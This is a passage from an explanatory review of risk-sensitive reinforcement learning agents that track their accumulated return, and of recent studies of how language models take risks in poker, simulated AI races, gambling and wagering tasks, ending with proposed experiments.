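| −4 | −3.97 |

Pires and colleagues suspect that the agent missed the target of 4 because its training data contained too few examples of such high returns. Scoring points is also probably harder than conceding them on purpose, which would explain why the agent had no trouble reaching a target of −4.

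Random starting stocks weren't enough in Pong, because episodes were much longer than in the grids. Pires and colleagues therefore added a step they call *stock editing*. They took recorded stretches of play, gave each one a new starting stock and recalculated the later stocks. The ball moves the same way whatever the score, so each recording could provide examples for many stocks. They couldn't obtain the results in the table without this step.

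They also shortened the episodes from 30 minutes to 25 seconds because of discounting. With a discount factor of 0.997 per step and 15 steps per second, a point scored after 25 seconds changes the return by only 0.32, and a point after a minute by 0.07. In a longer game, the agent could do little to correct its return towards the end.

All of these tests show that a preset target can control an agent's behavior. The agent has to use its accumulated return to stop at the right total, so the tests also show that a trained network can keep track of its score. But the grids involved no chance, and Pires and colleagues turned off the random repetition of actions that Atari tests usually include, so the agent never had to choose between a safe option and a gamble.

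### A safe exit and a risky one

The next test did involve such a choice. A grid had a safe exit worth 1 and a risky exit worth 3. To reach the risky exit, the agent had to cross a square that subtracted 2 from its return half of the time. The risky exit had the higher average return, but an agent that maximized the CVaR of its return for a small enough α should avoid it.

For each α, Pires and colleagues searched for the best starting stock and then ran the same trained network from that stock. With a small α, the agent went to the safe exit. As α increased, it went to the risky exit more often.

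The agent chose between the exits before it had received any reward, so this test shows that a preset target controls the agent's choice, but not that a gain or loss changes it. The result still fits the theory, in which a larger α requires a higher cutoff and so a lower starting stock. The network therefore took the gamble when its stock was low and refused it in the same square when its stock was higher.

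Some episodes ended with a return of zero, which is worse than taking the safe exit at any α. Pires and colleagues trace this to errors in the network's predictions. Their search could select a starting stock at which the network predicted no shortfall for any action, so all actions looked equally good and the agent moved at random. While it wandered without collecting rewards, discounting made its negative stock larger. With a discount factor of 0.997, a shortfall doubles in about 231 steps. Pires and colleagues report that the shortfall eventually became too large for any future reward to make up, and the agent's behaviour broke down.

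An agent with perfect predictions would be risk-neutral far below the cutoff, so it should still head for the exit with the higher average return. The trained agent may have failed because its network had little or no training on such low stocks.

### Less risk after a bad result

Pires and colleagues also trained an agent to maximize the average of its best outcomes. This objective, *optimistic CVaR*, uses a utility equal to the final stock if it is positive and zero if it is negative. In the test grid, the agent could move only right or down. Three moves to the right always gave a total of almost 3. Each move down the left-hand column gave a reward of 1.5 or 0 with equal probability, so three moves down gave a total between 0 and 4.5 before discounting and an average of about 2.24 after discounting.

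At α = 0.01, the agent aimed for the highest possible total and began by moving down. It reached that total in about one episode in eight, as one would expect if it kept moving down after each success. An agent that always moved down would also finish with nothing in one episode in eight (12.5%), but the trained agent did so in only about 3% of episodes.

The difference arose because, after a bad result, the agent no longer gambled every time. If the first move down gave no reward, the agent could not reach a total above 4. Every action then had an expected utility of zero, so the program chose between right and down at random. To finish with nothing, the agent had to be unlucky three times and randomly choose down twice, which has a probability of 1/8 × 1/4, or about 3.1%.

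This test comes closer than any other on this network to showing the shift in risk-taking. After the first move down, the agent was in the same square with the same options, whether it had earned 1.5 or nothing. It gambled again after earning 1.5, but only about half the time after earning nothing. It gambled less because it was indifferent between gambling and playing safe, not because it had come to prefer safety. If the program had always broken ties by choosing down, the agent would have kept gambling, whereas breaking them in favor of the higher average return would have made it more careful than it was.

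### Caution caused by prediction errors

A trained agent can also look cautious when its objective doesn't require caution. In another experiment by Pires and colleagues, the agent had to leave a grid as quickly as possible while keeping its total reward above a preset minimum. A short route took three steps and reduced its total reward by about 6, while a longer route took five steps and didn't reduce it.

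When the minimum was −7, the agent could take the short route without falling below it and usually did, averaging 3.4 steps. When the minimum was −6, the short route was still within the limit, but only just, and the agent rarely took it, averaging 4.9 steps. Pires and colleagues then made the penalty for falling below the minimum ten times as large. This should have made almost no difference, because the short route stayed within both limits, but the average at a minimum of −7 rose to 6.0 steps.

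Pires and colleagues suggest that the network slightly overestimated its shortfall, and that the large penalty magnified the error. Nothing in this grid was random, so the objective gave the agent no reason to keep a safety margin. If a trained agent became careful near a target, an experimenter would therefore need to check whether its utility function or its prediction errors caused the caution.

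### Savings goals and different kinds of discounting

Moghimi and colleagues trained a related network that receives the time step as well as the stock. In their main risk-sensitive task, the agent starts with savings of 100 and invests them in one of 15 portfolios, which range from mostly bonds to mostly shares. Halfway through, it can spend 100 on an early goal, and at the end it can spend 150 on a late goal. Its rewards are the values of the goals it achieves, not the money it makes.

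The table shows how often the agent achieved each goal over 30 periods when the late goal was worth twice as much as the early one.

| Objective | Discounting | Early goal | Late goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | None | 22.8% | 73.7% |
| Expected return | Exponential | 27.5% | 69.8% |
| Expected return | Hyperbolic | 43.8% | 58.7% |
| CVaR at α = 0.1 | None | 88.9% | 6.2% |
| CVaR at α = 0.1 | Hyperbolic | 84.2% | 8.7% |

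Hyperbolic discounting made the agents that maximized expected return choose the early goal more often. The CVaR agents took the early goal in most episodes with either kind of discounting. These results are averaged over all episodes, so they don't show whether an agent takes different risks after a gain or a loss.

Two things may explain why the CVaR agents so rarely achieved the late goal. Moghimi and colleagues observed that risk-sensitive agents tended to choose conservative portfolios, which seldom grew enough to pay for both goals. Achieving the early goal may also have brought the agent's stock up to its cutoff, where a pure CVaR objective would make the agent indifferent to the late goal.

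An experimenter could separate these explanations by comparing the portfolios the agent chooses in the second half with and without the early goal, at the same level of savings. The savings need to match because they are part of the ordinary state. The late goal has a fixed price, so even an agent that maximizes expected return may need to invest more boldly after a market loss. That change would be a response to its savings, not to its accumulated return.

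Two other experiments in the same paper cannot show the shift. In one, an agent chooses among six exits with different delays and payoffs. Moghimi and colleagues calculated that each combination of three levels of risk aversion and two kinds of discounting leads to a different choice. But the agent receives its only reward when it leaves, so it has no earlier gains or losses to respond to.

The other experiment trained agents on 50 Atari games to maximize expected return under hyperbolic discounting. One agent kept the time preferences it had at the start of the episode, while the other restarted its discounting at every step. The first did better in 39 games. It still did better in 33 when both received the time step as an input, which suggests that its advantage didn't come only from having that extra information.

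A similar comparison could test for changes in risk-taking. Two agents would observe their stock, one with a linear utility and the other with a curved one. The experimenter would record how often each accepts the same gamble after good and bad luck. If only the agent with the curved utility changed its behaviour, and in the direction its utility implies, prediction errors would be a less likely explanation for the change.

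## Language models with a running score

Language models seldom have an explicit utility function for their total return. Their objective comes partly from instructions in words and partly from habits acquired in training. A user may ask a model to play a game or manage a budget without saying whether a near miss is better than a heavy loss. Several 2026 studies measured how these models take risks, and a few compared models that were ahead with models that were behind. None made this comparison with a clear objective and a known deadline, so it is hard to say what the models should have done.

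### What three instructions predict

Suppose that on each turn of a game, a model must choose between 5 points for certain and a gamble with a 40% chance of winning 10 points and a 60% chance of losing 5. The gamble gains 1 point on average, so a model told to maximize its expected score should always take the 5 points.

If the model is told to finish with at least 100 points, its best choice depends on its score and the turns left. The table gives the chance of success for each choice, assuming the model plays optimally afterwards.

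| Score | Turns left | Take 5 points | Gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 | 0% | 40% |
| 90 | 2 | 100% | 40% |
| 95 | 1 | 100% | 40% |
| 95 | 2 | 100% | 64% |

The model should gamble only when it has 90 points and one turn left. With two turns left, it can reach 100 safely.

If a model is told to finish first, the score it needs depends on its rivals. The table still applies against a rival who has stopped on 99. If the rival stopped on 94, a model with 90 points and one turn left should take the 5 points, while a model with 85 should gamble. If the rival is still playing, the model also has to predict how the rival will respond to the score.

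### Pass-or-fail rewards in training

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. *F-GRPO* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which the reward has one value for a correct final answer and a lower value for a wrong one. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) shows that the checker's part of the objective is the average probability of solving a training problem. It is a threshold objective because partial progress earns no extra reward.

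Suppose a model is writing a program that must pass ten tests. Eight already pass, and the model has time for one more edit. A small fix would certainly make a ninth test pass, while a complete rewrite has a 30% chance of passing all ten and otherwise passes none. The small fix gives a higher average number of passed tests, nine compared with three, but if the model is rewarded only when all ten pass, it needs the rewrite to have any chance of a reward. If it had time for two small fixes that were both certain to work, it should make those instead.

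The claim that such training makes models gamble when they are about to fail is an inference from the objective, not an experimental finding. The training problems may have given the model little practice with this kind of choice, and what it learned may not carry over to a game or a budget.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) notes that if a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or no answer earns 0, guessing is never worse than declining to answer. If a wrong answer instead loses λ points, a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for λ = 1. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles with different penalties. With higher penalties, the model made fewer errors and was more accurate on the puzzles it answered. The penalty therefore changed how willing the model was to guess, but no score carried over from one puzzle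 to the next.

Pass-or-fail training, like other threshold objectives, also gives some actions equal expected reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that every policy that always passes has the same expected reward. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving away from the original model, and the best of these policies is then the one with the smallest penalty.

### Poker with a short stack

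*Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested six models at no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which players combine two private cards with shared ones and can bet up to all their chips. Each table had six players, who normally had 1,000 chips each. Two players had to place opening bets, called blinds, of 5 and 10 chips.

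Rong and colleagues measured how often a model voluntarily put chips in before the first shared cards appeared, and how often it raised at that stage. They then cut one player's stack to 500 or 100 chips and left the others at 1,000. They ran each condition ten times, with 100 hands per run.

| Model | Style with 1,000 chips | Change with a short stack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Aggressive: entered about 45% of hands | Still entered many hands, but raised less with 100 chips |
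| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Moderate | Entered clearly fewer hands and raised less |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Moderate | Largest fall in hands entered, and fewer raises |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cautious | Entered clearly fewer hands and raised less |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | Cautious | Entered slightly fewer hands |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cautious | Almost none |

Rong and colleagues conclude that most models became more cautious when their resources shrank. The models had no reason to gamble in this task, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that players who are behind should gamble. The prompt included instructions to choose a legal action and to consider their position, the odds and the stacks. It did not mention a goal, a prize, the results of earlier hands or the number of hands left.

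The experimenters assigned the short stacks, so the models that had them had not lost their chips either. In one run, a player lost 410 chips in the second hand and started the third with 1,000 again, so stacks appear to have been refilled after each hand. A short stack therefore did not bring a player closer to elimination.

Even a player who only wants to maximize expected chips may have good reason to enter fewer hands with a short stack, because the stack limits how much the player can win. Suppose a player who calls a bet of 10 has a one-in-twelve chance of winning as many chips as are in their own stack, and otherwise loses the 10. On average, the call gains about 74 chips with a stack of 1,000 but loses about 1 with a stack of 100.

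Another experiment by Rong and colleagues supports this explanation. They raised the larger blind from 10 to as much as 200 while every player kept 1,000 chips. No player was behind, but most models again entered fewer hands. As with short stacks, GPT-5.4 mainly cut back on raising and Gemini hardly changed. The models may have been responding to their stack size relative to the blinds rather than to their standing against other players.

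A tournament would give the chips a lasting value. *Empirical Validation of the Independent Chip Model* (Kim, 2025) examines the standard method for converting a player's stack into expected prize money. In this model, a player's chance of finishing first equals their share of all the chips. If only first place pays, doubling a stack doubles its value, so a player with a short stack gains nothing on average from a fair gamble.

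If lower places also pay, caution is the better strategy under the model. Suppose three players have equal stacks and the prizes are $70 for first place and $30 for second, so each stack is worth $33.33. A player who bets everything against one opponent on a fair coin toss either goes out with nothing or holds two thirds of the chips, which are worth $56.67. The bet is therefore worth $28.33 on average, less than the $33.33 stack the player started with. So even in a tournament, a language model that became cautious with few chips might be playing well.

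### A race with a prize for the leader

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, studied a game in which standing does affect the payoff. Each player represents a company in a race to develop AI. In every round, a safe move adds 1 to the player's progress, while an unsafe move adds 1.5 and earns a larger immediate payoff. The race lasts at least five rounds, then has a 20% chance of ending after each round. The leader wins a prize of 100 but may lose everything, and this risk rises with the share of its moves that were unsafe. A player who finishes behind doesn't face this risk.

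The table shows how often two models made unsafe moves in races with three to five players. Some prompts included a persona, which described the company's executive as accepting a certain level of risk.

| Model and prompt | Leading or tied | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no persona | 19.7% | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5-nano, risk-seeking persona | 63.2% | 54.3% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no persona | 83.6% | 84.8% | 86.5% |

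Without a persona, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, as one might expect from a player who wants to finish first. With a risk-seeking persona, it took more risks when it was ahead. GPT-5.4-nano took about the same risks whether it was ahead or behind.

These comparisons don't show that position caused the choices, because Pham and colleagues did not assign positions at random. They also warn that unsafe moves themselves put a player in the lead. Players already inclined to take risks will therefore be common among the leaders, which could explain the reversal.

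A selection effect could also produce the pattern without a persona. If everyone plays safe, all players are tied and count as leaders, so a race has a player in last place only after someone has made an unsafe move. The figures combine races in which the maximum chance of losing everything was 10%, 60% or 90%. If unsafe moves were more common when this maximum was low, more of the decisions made from last place would come from those races.

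### Past results and stated goals

*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) varied past gains and losses directly. Its prompts described a previous result and asked for the next wager, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs. Some results were *realized*, or settled, and others were *paper* gains or losses in an account that was still open. Earlier research had found that people tend to take more risk after a paper loss and less after a realized one. An agent with a fixed utility for its total return would treat paper and realized losses of the same size alike, but a reference point that moves when a loss is settled could explain the difference.

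The models responded to past results, but not in the same pattern as people. They wagered more after large paper losses and less after small paper losses or paper gains. They also wagered more after large realized losses than after small ones. Walsh and Barkett describe no target or deadline in the task, so the results can't show whether the models adjusted their risks to suit an objective.

They also examined the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 4B, and found a pattern that distinguished realized results from paper ones. Strengthening or reversing this pattern did not reliably change the model's wagers, so finding a representation of past results in a model is not enough to show that the representation drives its choices.

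*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested how setting a goal affects risk-taking. Six older, mostly small models repeatedly chose between leaving with their money and taking one of three gambles that all lost money on average. When prompted to set their own target, the models went bankrupt in about 36% of games, compared with 19% otherwise. They also chose the gamble with the most variable payoffs more often.

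This fits threshold theory, in which a player facing bad odds should bet boldly to reach a target. But in almost half of the games with goal-setting prompts, the models raised their targets during play, which a player with a fixed target would not do. When the prompt asked only for the highest final balance, bankruptcies did not fall, even though leaving immediately had the highest expected value. Lee and colleagues also found loss chasing, which need not follow from any objective over total return. The models' own bets changed their balances, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the score.

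Most studies of general risk attitudes do not vary past gains or losses. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered nine models single choices between a certain amount and an even gamble. When the models played for themselves, they valued a 50% chance of 20 tokens at between 9.1 and 10.4 tokens, close to its expected value of 10. Claude Opus 5 was the most cautious. They found that newer models were mostly closer to risk-neutral, perhaps because these models more often calculate the expected value and choose accordingly.

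The more realistic scenarios included some thresholds, such as a level below which a bridge would close or regulators would seize a bank. In these cases, models chose options other than the one with the highest expected value, and they made the same choices when the wording changed. Models can therefore respond to a stated threshold, but the scenarios did not test how they respond to a score above or below it.

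*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared six models' risk attitudes when flying a drone, assessing patients and investing. Five of the models ranked similarly from most cautious to boldest across the three tasks. The researchers reset each model's memory between trials, so the models had no earlier gains or losses to respond to.

Some studies vary a starting amount, which is closer to a change in score. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 gambled longest when it played a poor person with $50. But the poor persona also had an explicit survival goal, so the amount of money may not have caused the difference.

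### A test that would settle the question

An experimenter could separate these explanations with the game from the start of this section. The model would have 90 or 95 points, one or two turns left, and an instruction to maximize its expected score, reach 100, or beat a rival who has stopped on 99. Theory predicts gambling in only two of the twelve combinations, those where the model has 90 points and one turn left and is told to reach 100 or beat the rival. Other models would receive no objective, and their choices would show which instruction their default behaviour most resembles.

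To avoid the selection problem in the race, chance would have to determine the score before the model made any choices. The experimenter should also vary how the model reached that score. If a model gambles more often after falling from 110 to 90 than after rising from 70 to 90, it is responding to the loss itself, because its total and options are the same in both cases. Another check would be to subtract 50 from both the score and the target, which should leave every choice unchanged.

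*LUDOBENCH* (Jain and Kumar, 2026) tested six models on identical positions in the board game Ludo, with either a neutral history or one that described a grudge between players. The grudge changed some of the models' moves. A test of running scores would need a similar comparison, using a history that doesn't affect the score, to measure how much any mention of the past changes a model's choices.

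The experimenter would also have to check that the model understands the game. When Pham and colleagues questioned an older, small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, about their race, it recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time but updated the state correctly only 22.2% of the time. A model that loses track of its score may make the wrong choice even if it is trying to follow the instruction.

Some failures would be easy to recognize. If a model gambles at 90 points under every instruction, it has a general tendency to take risks when behind. A model that always chooses by expected points will take the certain 5 even with 90 points and one turn left, which guarantees that it misses the target. Mikaelson and colleagues' results make the second failure plausible for newer models, although their threshold scenarios suggest that a clearly stated target might prevent it.

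Researchers could use the same game to test the inference about pass-or-fail training. They would train two copies of a model on the same multi-step tasks, rewarding one copy for each part it completes and the other only for finishing the whole task. They would then give both copies the game with no stated objective. If the copy with the pass-or-fail reward gambled more often than the other copy at 90 points with one turn left, but not with two turns left, its training would be the likely cause.
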